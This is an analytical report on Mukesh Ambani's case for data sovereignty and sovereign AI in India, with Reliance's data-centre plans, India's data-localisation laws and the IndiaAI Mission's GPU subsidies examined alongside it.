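# Mukesh Ambani's case for sovereign AI and the Indian government's AI policy

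## What has Mukesh Ambani said about Indian data, computing and AI?

Mukesh Ambani is the chairman and managing director of Reliance Industries, the Indian conglomerate his father, Dhirubhai, founded. Since 2018 he has argued that Indians should own India's data, and in recent years he has also argued that India should build its own AI. Reliance built its business in oil and chemicals, then spent a decade making expensive, risky investments that expanded it into much of Indian daily life, as The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet?* (2026) describes. In the year to March 2026 it had revenue of $124.0 billion and a net profit of $10.1 billion, according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026). Jio, the mobile network it opened in 2016, has more than 524 million users. In June 2026 the board of Jio Platforms, Reliance's telecom and digital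 subsidiary, approved a draft prospectus for a stock-market listing. The Economist had estimated Jio Platforms' likely value at $130 billion to $150 billion.

Jio's history is closely tied to Digital India, the government's programme for digital infrastructure, online public services and internet access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched the programme on 1 July 2015 at a stadium in Delhi, with Ambani on the platform. According to Industrial Economist's *JIO mere Laal…*, an opinion piece hostile to Reliance, Ambani praised the government at length and promised to invest more than Rs 250,000 crore to support the programme (a crore is ten million, so this was Rs 2.5 trillion, or roughly $39 billion at the time). Jio started about a year later, with front-page newspaper advertisements featuring Modi.

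Ambani has claimed a large share of the credit for what followed. In *Reliance at the Forefront of Building a Deep-tech Economy for Viksit Bharat*, his address to the 2025 shareholder meeting, Ambani (2025) called Jio the backbone of Modi's Digital India mission. He has a case on internet access, since Jio's arrival sharply lowered the price of mobile data. He also credited Jio with laying the foundation for Aadhaar, the national digital identity. That is a stretch, because the government issued the first Aadhaar numbers in 2010, before Jio launched.

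### What "sovereign AI" means

Sovereign AI is AI whose data, computing or models a country controls. People who use the phrase often disagree without noticing, because each of these can be Indian in three ways. It can be located in India, Indians can own it, or Indians can decide what happens to it.

| Layer | Location | Ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Do servers in India hold it? | Does it belong to Indian people or firms? | Who decides who may read, sell or move it? |
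| Computing | Do the data centres stand in India? | Do Indians own the buildings and chips? | Who can ration it, reprice it or switch it off? |
| Models | Do they run on machines in India? | Does an Indian developer hold the rights? | Who can retrain, restrict or withdraw them? |

The tests for sovereign AI often give different results. An American company's data centre in Gujarat passes the location test for computing but fails the ownership test. If anyone may download a foreign model, Indian users can run it on Indian machines and adapt it as they like, though no Indian owns it.

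Ambani comes closest to defining sovereign AI in his May 2026 letter to Reliance Industries shareholders, the *Chairman and Managing Director’s Statement*, where he aspires to capabilities "designed in India, scaled in India" and open to every Indian. This description covers where the work happens and who benefits, but not who owns the result, which was his central concern when he spoke about data eight years earlier.

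### Data colonisation, 2018 and 2019

Ambani spoke at a conference in Mumbai on 19 December 2018, during a dispute over data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. That April the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had ordered companies to keep their payments data only in India. Google and others complained about the six-month deadline. The government was also considering a data-security law and an e-commerce policy that would apply the requirement much more widely.

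Ambani sided with the government. In remarks carried by The Week, he called data the new oil and the new wealth, and said India had to bring the control and ownership of its data home. He described the situation as "data colonisation" and said it was as bad as earlier forms of colonisation, and that data freedom was as important as the independence India won in 1947.

He then argued that a person's data belongs to that person and to no corporation, "whether it be Indian or global". He compared it to money left in a bank locker for safekeeping, which the bank may not gamble on the stock market, keeping the winnings and handing back the original hundred rupees. He said a company that uses or monetises someone's data must openly share the gains. He applied the same principle to small shops and large businesses, and contrasted a decentralised India with a China where few hold power.

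The two arguments lead to different policies. If data belongs to the individual, the same rules should bind Reliance and Google, and India needs laws on consent and revenue sharing. If the problem is Indian wealth leaving India, the rules should mainly bind foreign companies, and localisation looks like a remedy. But localisation doesn't protect individuals, because a company can misuse their records as easily on a server in Mumbai as on one in Oregon. Ambani combined the two arguments, and the phrase "data colonisation" made that easy because it can describe harm to either the Indian people or the country.

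A month later, in January 2019, he took the case to Modi directly. At the Vibrant Gujarat Summit, an investment conference in the Prime Minister's home state, he drew a parallel with Mahatma Gandhi's movement against colonial rule and called for a new movement against data colonisation. Data should be in the hands of Indian people, he repeated, and "not by corporates, especially global corporations". He told Modi that he was sure the Prime Minister would make this a principal goal of Digital India, as Firstpost's *Vibrant Gujarat Summit 2019* (2019) reported. (Reliance is the sole beneficiary of the trust that controls Firstpost's publisher, which the outlet disclosed under its report.)

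In the same speech, Ambani announced an online shopping platform that would connect Jio, which already had over 280 million subscribers, with Reliance's shops and small retailers. He said India had more than 3 crore (30 million) of these small retailers. The platform would compete with Amazon and Walmart, and the government had tightened its rules on foreign-owned online retailers only weeks before. Ambani was therefore asking the state to restrain foreign companies' hold on Indian customers while he announced a rival service for the same customers, though this does not make his argument wrong.

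### From data to AI, 2023 to 2025

By August 2023 the shareholder meeting had become his platform for AI. Daily Excelsior's *Jio promises AI to everyone, everwhere and we shall deliver* quotes him promising AI to everyone, everywhere, the formula he had once used for broadband, and saying that Jio Platforms wanted to lead the development of "India-specific AI models". India had the scale, the data and the talent, he argued, and lacked the machines. He therefore committed Reliance to as much as 2,000 megawatts of AI-ready computing, according to Storyboard18's *Reliance AGM* (2023). (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw.)

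A year later, Ambani told the August 2024 meeting that Reliance would build gigawatt-scale data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat and run them entirely on its own green energy. He called this the groundwork for "a truly national AI infrastructure", according to excerpts published by BW Businessworld. He said AI applications would become cheaper in India than anywhere else in the world.

Outlook Business' *Mukesh Ambani Unveils Mega Plan At Reliance AGM* also records a smaller announcement, that Jio would give its users 100 gigabytes of free cloud storage. The offer fits awkwardly with his speeches of 2018 and 2019. The storage is much like the locker in his 2018 comparison, with Jio in the role of the bank. By August 2025 more than 40 million people had backed up photographs and documents there, and Jio was demonstrating software that would recognise a picture of an identity card and file it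 under identity documents.

At the August 2025 meeting, Ambani announced a new subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence, with four missions: to build the Jamnagar data centres, to house partnerships with foreign technology companies, to sell AI services to Indian consumers and businesses, and to recruit researchers and engineers. In the same address, he announced a deeper alliance with Google and a joint venture with Meta. He used the word "sovereign" to describe the Meta venture, which would take Meta's open models and provide "sovereign hosting and governance within India". Here "sovereign" refers to where a model made in California runs and whose rules govern it.

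### The February 2026 speech

Ambani's fullest statement is his keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, which FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) prints in full. He began by calling Modi the summit's "guide, philosopher and leader" and said AI would help deliver Viksit Bharat, the government's goal of a developed India by 2047, the centenary of independence. He then described two futures. In one, computing is concentrated, others control the data, and barriers of capital and geography keep capability in the rich countries of the Global North. In the other, AI is affordable to all. Citing the Prime Minister, he said India believes in the second.

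Ambani then made three announcements. The first was that Jio would bring "intelligence" to every citizen, every sector of the economy and every government service. It included the line that sums up his position, "India cannot afford to rent intelligence." In the next sentence, which began with "therefore", he promised to cut the cost of intelligence as sharply as Jio had cut the cost of data. That does not follow, because a lower price does not change who owns the AI. A farmer or a ministry that buys AI from Jio will still be renting it, but from an Indian company. There may be good reasons to prefer an Indian supplier, such as protection against a foreign one cutting India off, but Ambani did not give them in this speech.

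In his second announcement, Ambani said Jio and Reliance would invest Rs 10 lakh crore, about $110 billion, over seven years starting in 2026. He called it "patient, disciplined, nation-building capital" and denied that it was speculative or meant to chase a valuation. He did not say what the money would buy, so listeners had to infer that it was for AI from the occasion and the computing plans that came next.

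How much the pledge would add to Reliance's spending depends on what it covers, which Ambani did not specify. Rs 10 lakh crore over seven years averages about Rs 1.43 lakh crore a year. Reliance reported to shareholders that its capital spending across all its businesses was Rs 1.44 lakh crore in the year to March 2026. If the pledge covers all of the group's investment, Reliance has promised to keep investing at its present rate. If it covers AI alone, Reliance would have to spend the equivalent of its entire current capital budget on AI every year until 2032. Neither Ambani's letter of May 2026 nor his June address to shareholders repeats the figure, so it remains unclear which he meant. Even a tenth of the sum would be nearly ten times the outlay of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme.

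The third announcement was what he called India's sovereign compute infrastructure, the only place in the speech where the word "sovereign" appears. It has three parts:

- Data centres at Jamnagar, with more than 120 megawatts due in the second half of 2026 and a path to gigawatt scale, for training models and for running them.
- Up to 10 gigawatts of surplus green power, mostly solar, from Kutch in Gujarat and from Andhra Pradesh.
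- A nationwide layer of "edge" computing, meaning smaller machines placed inside Jio's network and close to users, so that answers come back fast and cheaply.

The 120 megawatts is the only part with a near-term date, and it is 6 per cent of the 2,000 megawatts he mentioned in 2023.

He then set out five principles that he called non-negotiable. AI should serve advanced manufacturing and reach farms, small firms and the informal sector. It should work in all Indian languages. Responsibility, security, data residency and trust should be core guarantees. Jio would prove that AI creates skilled work and does not take jobs away. Finally, he said that competition in AI had moved from having the best model to building the strongest ecosystem. Jio would therefore work with Indian companies, start-ups and universities and with the best technology companies abroad, "not as importers of intelligence,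 but as co-architects".

Ambani demands less in his principle on data than he did in his speeches of 2018 and 2019. Data residency only requires that data be kept in the country, so a foreign company with a server in Mumbai can comply. He has dropped the demand that Indians, and not corporations of any nationality, own their data. He has also dropped the word "colonisation", and now treats foreign companies as co-architects rather than colonisers. The principle on ecosystems shows a change on models too. In 2023 Jio was to lead in building Indian models, while in 2026 foundation models are among the breakthroughs to which it will "aspire".

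Ambani's softer line on foreign companies could be a sign of maturity, since nobody in India could build frontier AI without foreign chips and research, and a partnership on Indian soil may be the best bargain available. That would not explain what happened to the individual's claim against Indian companies. In June 2026 Ambani told shareholders that Reliance Retail's "wealth of data" helped it to offer the best products and services. Under the rule he set out in 2018, customers should get a share of any gain from that data, but he described no way of paying it in either the February or the June speech.

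Ambani said little about the dangers of AI in his February speech. He promised no net harm to jobs and guaranteed trust. He said more about concentrated power, asking whether AI would gather power "in the hands of a few" and warning that inequality could widen within societies as well as between nations. He did not ask what it would mean for one Indian group to supply AI to every citizen and every government service. He also did not mention misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks, or the possibility that people might lose control of AI, although he described the new systems as able to "learn, speak, analyse, move and produce autonomously". The slot was short, at fifteen minutes according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Mukesh Dhirubhai Ambani* (2026), but his cautions elsewhere are also mild. TelecomTalk quotes him advising students to use ChatGPT when they need it and to keep their own critical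 thinking.

### A national mission, June 2026

At the shareholder meeting of 19 June 2026, Ambani gave a new reason for his position. He opened by congratulating Modi on becoming the longest-serving elected Prime Minister, then argued that six years of shocks, from the pandemic to the war in West Asia, showed that India must become *atma nirbhar*, or self-reliant (a favourite word of Modi's), in critical resources and technologies. He said self-sufficiency in energy and in AI "must become our national missions" and that Reliance was playing a leading role in both.

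This argument, which rests on security of supply, is better than the one about rent. Reliance also had a recent example, since the disruption of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 had just shown the risk of depending on imported fuel. Ambani was more open about the commercial side than he had been in February, and he presented the company's interest as aligned with the country's, saying "What is good for India is good for Reliance." He said Reliance Intelligence aimed to be a profitable business serving consumers, enterprises and governments, and that it would lead the Indian market.

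But the plans presented at the meeting for the two missions differed in their use of foreign technology. Mukesh Ambani's son Anant, who runs the energy businesses, described a "fully sovereign" clean-energy system with no imported fuel and "no foreign technology". For AI, Mukesh Ambani named Google, Meta and Nvidia as the right partners. Another son, Akash, who runs Jio, told shareholders that the right path was to combine the best global technologies with Indian infrastructure and "India-first governance".

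## Has the government adopted the data rules he asked for?

The government has adopted part of what Ambani asked for. Companies must keep payment and telecom data in India, and from May 2027 the government can order large companies to keep other personal data there too. But under the main data-protection law, most personal data may leave the country. None of the rules gives Indians ownership of their data or a share of what companies earn from it, which were his other demands in 2018.

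| Rule | What must stay in India | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank directive, April 2018 | All payment data, though a copy may go abroad for cross-border payments | Payment companies and banks, Indian or foreign | In force |
| Draft e-commerce policy, 2018 | Data from social media, search engines and online shops, after two years | Companies in those businesses | Never adopted |
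| Draft personal-data bill, 2018 | One copy of all personal data, and every copy of "critical" data | Companies handling personal data | Replaced by later drafts |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Nothing by default, but the government may block transfers to countries it names | Companies handling personal data, Indian or foreign | Transfer clause starts in May 2027 |
| Rules under that Act, 2025 | Whatever personal data the government specifies | Large or sensitive data holders that the government designates | Starts in May 2027 |
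| Telecom rules, July 2026 | Call, message and network data | Operators of communication infrastructure | In force |

### Where policy moved towards him and where it retreated

The toughest rule, the Reserve Bank's payments directive, came before his speeches. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gives only one reason for the rule, that the bank needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the records. The bank later relaxed the directive slightly in a set of answers to companies' questions, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*. A company may process a payment abroad if it deletes the data there within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier, and stores it only in India afterwards. Neither document deals with who owns the records.

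The Reserve Bank enforced its order by barring Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers from July 2021 to June 2022, according to *India's data fortress is a maze of conflicts* in The Daily Brief, a newsletter from the stockbroker Zerodha.

The draft e-commerce policy was the closest officials came to what Ambani wanted, but the government never adopted it. It would have extended local storage rules to much of the consumer internet. Google, Facebook and Amazon would have had two years to move their Indian data onto local servers, and the government would have had access to that data, subject to privacy rules, according to *It's Mukesh Ambani who could become Amazon's biggest rival in India*, a Bloomberg column in ThePrint.

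On personal data in general, policy moved away from his position. In 2018 a committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna proposed that companies keep at least one live copy of all personal data in India, and that they process "critical personal data", a category the government would define, only in India. By 2022 the government planned instead to allow transfers to a "whitelist" of approved countries. Critics said this could break global business processes until the government published the list, as Conventus Law recounts. In March 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, confirmed that the government had reversed this approach and would let companies send data anywhere except to countries on a blacklist, according to IAPP's *Minister confirms data transfer restrictions in India's draft data protection bill* (2023).

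Jio opposed this change, as did Airtel, its main rival in mobile telecoms, and the payments company Paytm. All three belong to the Internet and Mobile Association of India, which had to attach a disclaimer to its 2023 comments on the bill because some large members held the opposite view. According to The Daily Brief, the three companies made a separate submission asking for a whitelist. Parliament passed the blacklist, and section 16 of India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) lets the government restrict transfers to countries it names. Stricter rules for particular industries, such as the payments directive, remain in force.

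The government then took back some of this freedom in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). Rule 13(4) covers "significant data fiduciaries", which are companies the government designates for reasons such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. They must keep in India any personal data the government specifies on a committee's advice, along with records of where that data travels. The rule could cover a few narrow categories of data or nearly everything Google and Jio hold.

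These powers have no effect yet. The main rules start on 13 May 2027, as Bhumi Sharma notes in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (2026), a guide for companies. The Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose penalties, had no chairperson or members in mid-November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

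Telecom policy has moved further towards localisation. In July 2026 the Department of Telecommunications required operators to store all call, message and network data only in India, as Pudhari News' *DoT Telecom Rules* (2026) reported. The Daily Brief lists tower companies, internet exchange points and satellite gateways among those that must comply.

The Act matches Ambani's 2018 speech in one respect, by imposing the same duties on Indian and foreign companies. People will be able to see a summary of the data a company holds on them, correct it, have it erased and withdraw their consent. These rights are useful, but they are not property rights, and the Act does not require a company that profits from someone's data to pay that person.

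### Reliance and the 2018 e-commerce task force

Reliance executives joined four of the nine sub-groups of the task force that the commerce ministry had set up to write the e-commerce draft, the technology news site FactorDaily reported in August 2018. An unnamed corporate affairs executive from a large e-commerce company, who was in the meetings, said the Reliance executives proposed that Indians' data should not leave India. FactorDaily also reported that Akhil Prasad, a corporate affairs executive at Reliance, told a closed meeting that restrictions on Amazon should not apply to Indian companies. The discussions reportedly went ahead without Amazon, Uber or Flipkart, the Indian online retailer that Walmart was buying, although Flipkart had sent people to the first meeting.

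This is weak evidence that Reliance shaped the policy. Most of FactorDaily's sources are anonymous, and the one who attributed the data proposal to Reliance worked in an industry that Reliance was about to enter. FactorDaily wrote that the extent of Reliance's influence was unclear, and a Reliance executive called the draft "a joint effort". An official offered another explanation, that the ruling party wanted to please small traders before the coming elections. FactorDaily also disclosed that Paytm's founder was an investor in FactorDaily's owner, though it said investors had no influence on its reporting. Paytm favoured localisation too, so it isn't clear how that interest might have biased the reporting. The Bloomberg column's claim that Reliance executives "helped shape" the rules is not independent confirmation, because it cites FactorDaily, and it is firmer than FactorDaily's own wording.

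The claim about what Reliance asked for is much easier to believe, because Reliance Jio had made the same request in writing a year earlier. In its 2017 reply to a telecom regulator's consultation on data privacy and ownership, Jio asked the regulator to mandate local hosting of data, citing laws in Russia and China. That was more than a year before Ambani made localisation a patriotic cause.

Jio also wrote in the filing that a person's rights over their data should always override those of the company holding it, except where national security is at stake. It wanted explicit consent for commercial use, and said customers should be able to make a company return and destroy their data.

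Jio then asked for exceptions that would have suited it. It wanted the rules to exclude anonymised data, so that companies could share that data and build products on it without asking anyone. This is a large exception, since a retailer can learn a lot about what a town buys without knowing anyone's name. Jio also argued that telecom companies were already adequately regulated and that their customers had "relevant and sufficient control" of their data. It said the new rules were needed for apps, device makers and cloud companies. Jio did not propose sharing the gains with customers, which Ambani would demand the following year.

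### Why storing data in India does not make it Indian-owned

Suppose an American company runs a shopping app for Indians and keeps their records on servers it rents from an Indian data-centre owner in Mumbai. The company complies with any localisation rule, but it still decides what to collect, which advertisements to show and whether to train an AI model on the records, and the profits go to its shareholders. The data-centre owner collects rent but has no right to use the records, and the customers have no more control over them than before.

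Indian law treats the arrangement in much the same way. Under the 2023 Act, the American company is the "data fiduciary", which decides why and how to process the data, and a firm that hosts the records on its behalf is only a "data processor". In an example in the 2025 rules, a company that hires a cloud provider to hold customer records remains responsible for them, and must ensure that the provider keeps the data and logs for at least a year before erasing them.

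Localisation does not fully secure control either. The Daily Brief points out that a US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American police compel a US company to hand over data it controls, wherever the server is. In Business Standard's *Airtel seeks sovereign stack to control Indians' data processed overseas* (2026), Rahul Vatts, a senior executive at Airtel, said it is wrong to equate keeping data in the country with sovereignty over it. He said India should care about who runs the "control plane", the software that administers a cloud. Airtel would profit if the government agreed, because it sells "sovereign" cloud services and is building data centres, but he is right that keeping data in India does not guarantee control over it.

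Rule 15 of the 2025 rules comes closer to addressing the problem. It lets the Indian government set conditions on giving personal data to a foreign state or anyone under its control. The US government could then order an American company to hand over data that India forbids it to share.

The Act covers processing abroad if it relates to offering goods or services to people in India, which also weakens the case for local storage. The best reply, made in Jio's 2017 filing, is that Indian authorities have little practical power over a company with no presence in the country. A court could at least enforce an order against a server in India.

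### Who gains from localisation

**Police and regulators.** Jio told the regulator that foreign servers delayed even routine enquiries by law enforcement. This is the most practical argument for localisation, but localisation helps the police most when a company holds readable records and no foreign law stops it from handing them over. Moving a server to India does not help the police read messages encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The Daily Brief also notes that another American law, the Stored Communications Act, bars American technology companies from giving the content of users' communications to foreign governments.

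In *Clouded with uncertainty*, the lawyer Ananth Padmanabhan argues that the Reserve Bank confused supervision with storage. India's finance ministry had pointed out that a local copy, with the original kept elsewhere, would meet the bank's needs at less cost. This seems right to the extent that supervision was the aim, since an inspector with a full copy can see everything. Banning storage abroad helps only if India also wants to keep the data out of foreign hands, and the bank weakened that protection when it allowed the data to be processed abroad for up to a day.

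Giving the police easier access to data also makes surveillance easier. The government may exempt any state agency from the Act on grounds that include security and public order. Under rule 23, it may demand information from a company and, where disclosure could harm national security, forbid the company to tell the person concerned. Neither power depends on where the data is stored, but both are easier to enforce when the server is in India.

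A legal duty to store data in India gives data-centre owners such as Airtel and Jio customers who might otherwise use cheaper servers abroad. Airtel has been investing Rs 1,500 crore (Rs 15 billion) a year in its data-centre business and aims to grow from about 120 megawatts to a gigawatt within four years, according to The Daily Brief. Jio is building at Jamnagar. Companies also want servers close to their users, and foreign companies can build their own data centres in India, so The Daily Brief goes too far in saying that nobody would have a business case for building there without such a duty.

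Supporters see this as industrial policy, since India would gain capacity and skills that it now buys from others. The burden falls mainly on start-ups, which can't easily pay for separate Indian systems, and possibly on exporters. India's software-services industry handles European and American data, and in trade talks in the early 2010s India asked the European Union to let more of that data come to India. That request is awkward to make while restricting the flow of data out of India. The Act does ease the burden on exporters at home by exempting them from most of its duties when they process foreigners' data under contract for foreign clients.

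If storage rules raise Amazon's costs, Reliance's shops probably gain only a little, because Amazon can afford servers. They gain far more from the rule that bars foreign-funded online retailers from holding their own stock in India. Amazon's skill in logistics is less useful without its own stock, while Reliance Retail is free to own its goods and warehouses. The Bloomberg column identified this as the core of the contest. The government tightened these rules in December 2018, though it never adopted the draft's data clause.

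Mastercard, Visa and American Express had more than 70 per cent of the Indian card market in 2018. They asked the Reserve Bank to let them continue storing payment data abroad if they also kept a copy in India. It refused, and they eventually spent millions on Indian storage because the market was growing too fast to leave. India can clearly make foreign companies move their data storage, but the payments case offers no evidence on whether it could use the same leverage to win a share of profits or technology. One drawback of this pressure is that the United States treats the payment rules as a trade barrier.

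Business Standard's editorial *Data protectionism* (2019) answered Ambani most directly, a few days after his January 2019 speech. It agreed that Indians should own their data, but argued that they should therefore be free to give it to a foreign company that offers a better price or service, with some limits for national security. It called his distinction between global and Indian corporations "somewhat self-serving" and warned of a digital "Bombay Club", a reference to the industrialists who sought protection from foreign competition in the 1990s.

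Ambani's self-interest does not settle whether he is right. In *Raja Mandala*, a newspaper column from the same month, C. Raja Mohan (2019) compared him with Jack Ma of Alibaba, who wanted freer e-commerce across borders, and Tim Cook of Apple, who wanted strict privacy laws. Each was asking for rules that suited his business. Ambani could reply to the editorial that one shopper has no bargaining power against Google, so the state must bargain for everyone. I think that is a reasonable case for state action, but it doesn't justify treating Indian companies more gently, because a shopper has no more bargaining power against Reliance than against Google.

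## How much public support for AI computing reaches Reliance?

Very little public money reaches Reliance through the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Jio Platforms is one of about fifteen companies allowed to rent out processors under the mission, and it offers about 2 per cent of the processors. If customers used all of Jio's processors around the clock, the rent would come to less than a thousandth of Jio Platforms' income. Tax relief, cheap loans and state incentives for data centres could be worth much more, but there is little evidence so far of what Reliance has received from them.

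### How the mission pays for computing

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, about $1.2 billion, over five years. One aim was to ensure "the tech sovereignty of India", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The mission has seven "pillars", which the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) described to Parliament in *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025): computing, AI models, public datasets, applications, training, finance for start-ups, and safety. Computing gets more than 40 per cent of the money, according to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

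The government has ordered one large machine of its own for a state data centre in Delhi. But most of the mission's computing consists of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, that belong to private companies. The government helps people rent them:

1. Companies bid an hourly price for each type of GPU. Nineteen applied in the first round and ten qualified. IndiaAI (2025), the agency that runs the mission, opened their price bids on 22 January 2025.
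2. IndiaAI approves the lowest bidder for each type first. Other companies can join at the same price or a lower one, and the ministry planned to invite new bids every quarter, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025).
3. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies apply for GPU time through an online portal. A committee reviews every request for a subsidy, as the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science explains in a study that Amazon's cloud business supported.
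4. The state pays up to 40 per cent of an approved bill. The user pays the rest to the company providing the GPUs.

If a university rents a GPU at Rs 115.85 an hour, the average price in the first round, the full subsidy covers about Rs 46 and the university pays about Rs 70. The provider earns Rs 115.85 with or without the subsidy, so it gains from the subsidy only if the lower price brings in more customers. The government advertises a rate of Rs 65 an hour, which it says is nearly a third of the global average cost (Press Information Bureau, *Democratising AI in India*, 2026).

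Companies building large models may get better terms. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* cites a report that the state pays their whole computing bill. But the same article puts the subsidy for Sarvam AI, which had the largest allocation, at Rs 98.68 crore, or 40 per cent of the project's Rs 246.71 crore cost. Either the report is wrong or the state covers the rest in some other way.

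### A small budget, mostly unspent

The mission's yearly budgets have been far smaller than its outlay suggests.

| Financial year | First budget | Revised budget | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | Rs 552 crore | Rs 173 crore | Rs 19.24 crore |
| 2025-26 | Rs 2,000 crore | Rs 800 crore | – |
| 2026-27 | Rs 1,000 crore | – | – |

The first-year budget and its revision come from Outlook Business's *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*, and the other figures come from Takshashila Institution. If the government spends everything it has set aside for the second and third years, it will have spent Rs 1,819 crore, or 18 per cent of the outlay, in the first three of the five years.

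Even that may be optimistic. IndiaAI had received only Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary answer cited on the personal website veda.ng. Takshashila writes that the mission had already "disbursed" more than Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidies, which is hard to reconcile with the amount received. That sum probably includes money the government has promised but not yet paid. The Centre for Society and Policy put the total subsidy commitment at about Rs 440 crore in November 2025.

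These sums are small compared with Reliance's planned investment and profits. The group's Rs 10 lakh crore investment pledge is about 96 times the mission's entire outlay. The outlay is also about a third of the Rs 30,049 crore profit that Jio Platforms made in 2025-26, according to Bajaj Broking's *Jio Platforms IPO*, a summary of the company's share prospectus.

### Jio's 1,000 GPUs

IndiaAI lists 45,081 GPUs and similar chips from 14 bidders. Jio Platforms offers 1,000 of them, or 2.2 per cent, made up of 752 Nvidia H200s and 248 AMD MI300Xs. Yotta Data Services, backed by the Hiranandani Group, offers 17,408. Jio and two other companies offer the fewest, at 1,000 each.

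Google supplies far more of the mission's computing than Reliance does. Two of the Indian bidders, Ishan Infotech and Sify, use Google's cloud, and together they offer 9,056 chips, a fifth of the total. So the mission does not insist on Indian ownership for computing.

In the first round, Jio was the lowest bidder for one version of the H200, at Rs 146.38 an hour, and for the MI300X, at Rs 210.28, according to price tables from the Press Information Bureau. In the second round, a smaller company, Cyfuture, undercut Jio's MI300X price by 20 per cent, according to a later release from the bureau. The first-round tables put Jio's H200 price 82 per cent below the market, but this overstates the discount because the market prices are inconsistent. They list the same chip at Rs 795 an hour when rented singly and Rs 524 when rented in a set of eight. Even so, the bids show no sign that the state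 is paying Jio a premium.

Jio was slow to deliver its GPUs. At a review meeting on 16 June 2025, IndiaAI pointed out that Jio and another provider, CtrlS, had not yet deployed any, Outlook Business reported. By then, providers had installed more than 17,300 GPUs. The two companies replied that they had until 7 August. Jio was still buying its chips and expected to finish connecting them to the government's portal by the third quarter of 2025, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*.

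It is unclear whether Jio met the deadline. Jio's *GPU Virtual Machine NVIDIA* and *GPU Virtual Machine AMD* show that its commercial cloud now offers both types of chip, so it has presumably bought some. It was also still among the mission's successful bidders in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Neither fact shows that anyone has used a Jio GPU through the mission.

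Suppose, though, that Jio installed all 1,000 GPUs and rented them out for all 8,760 hours of a year. At Rs 150 an hour, the average first-round price for high-end GPUs, Jio would earn Rs 131 crore. That would add about 0.09 per cent to Jio Platforms' total income, which was Rs 1,49,759 crore (about Rs 1.5 trillion) in 2025-26. Using Jio's own first-round bids instead of the average gives Rs 142 crore. If the state paid 40 per cent of every bill, the public contribution would be Rs 53 crore on the lower figure. Jio would also have to pay for chips, electricity and staff, so its profit would be smaller than its earnings from the GPUs.

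The assumption that no GPU is idle is generous. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026. By August the government had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 subsidised projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). About 1,060 GPUs running nonstop could supply that in a year. The total probably excludes the model builders, because Sarvam's allocation alone appears to be larger.

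*Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms* (Das, 2025) is more optimistic. It reported in July 2025 that the mission was helping local cloud companies grow significantly, and named Jio alongside Yotta and Tata Communications. This is easy to believe for Yotta, but Jio had reportedly installed nothing for the mission two weeks earlier, so any growth in its cloud business must have come from other customers.

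### Who gets the money for Indian models

More than 85 per cent of the computing subsidy has gone to companies and institutes that are building Indian AI models, by Takshashila's count. IndiaAI received over 500 proposals and chose twelve teams in the first two phases, all of which the Press Information Bureau named in February 2026:

- Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI
- Avaatar AI, Zenteiq, Gen Loop and Shodh AI
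- BharatGen, a project led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay
- Intellihealth, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab

No Reliance company is among them. The programme is open to big business, since Tech Mahindra belongs to the Mahindra Group, another large conglomerate. It is unclear whether Jio applied.

By August 2026 the number of selected proposals had risen to 20. Ministers told Parliament that the applicants would keep the intellectual property, so the state is helping to pay for models it will not own. ANI's report names only four of the developers, all from the original twelve, so it is unclear whether a Reliance company has joined since.

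Reliance could also earn money by renting GPUs to the model builders, but Yotta has the advantage there. It supplied the 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs that the government allocated to Sarvam, four times the total number of GPUs that Jio has offered.

### New terms, and IndiaAI Mission 2.0

The government is now changing the terms in favour of GPU owners. Officials told Business Standard in October 2026 that the government would encourage providers to sell computing to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, as the industry had requested. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will also buy five years of GPU time from the winners and give it to users as they apply.

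This is a much better deal for providers. Under the original scheme, a company that bought GPUs lost money if nobody rented them. The state will now carry that risk for five years. If it buys every hour of 10,000 GPUs over that period at the earlier average price of Rs 115 an hour, it will pay about Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half of the mission's outlay and five times its budget for 2026-27.

Jio may not benefit from the guarantee. According to government tender data, nine companies reached the technical stage of the fourth round, which appears to be the round the officials described. They included Yotta, Tata Communications and E2E Networks, but not Jio.

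A second phase, IndiaAI Mission 2.0, is still a plan. *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that AI infrastructure companies wanted the government to double the mission's outlay in September 2025, but an official said the ministry was not considering it. But by January 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw expected to finish the first phase within five to six months and start a better-funded second one, according to Athrady's *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*.

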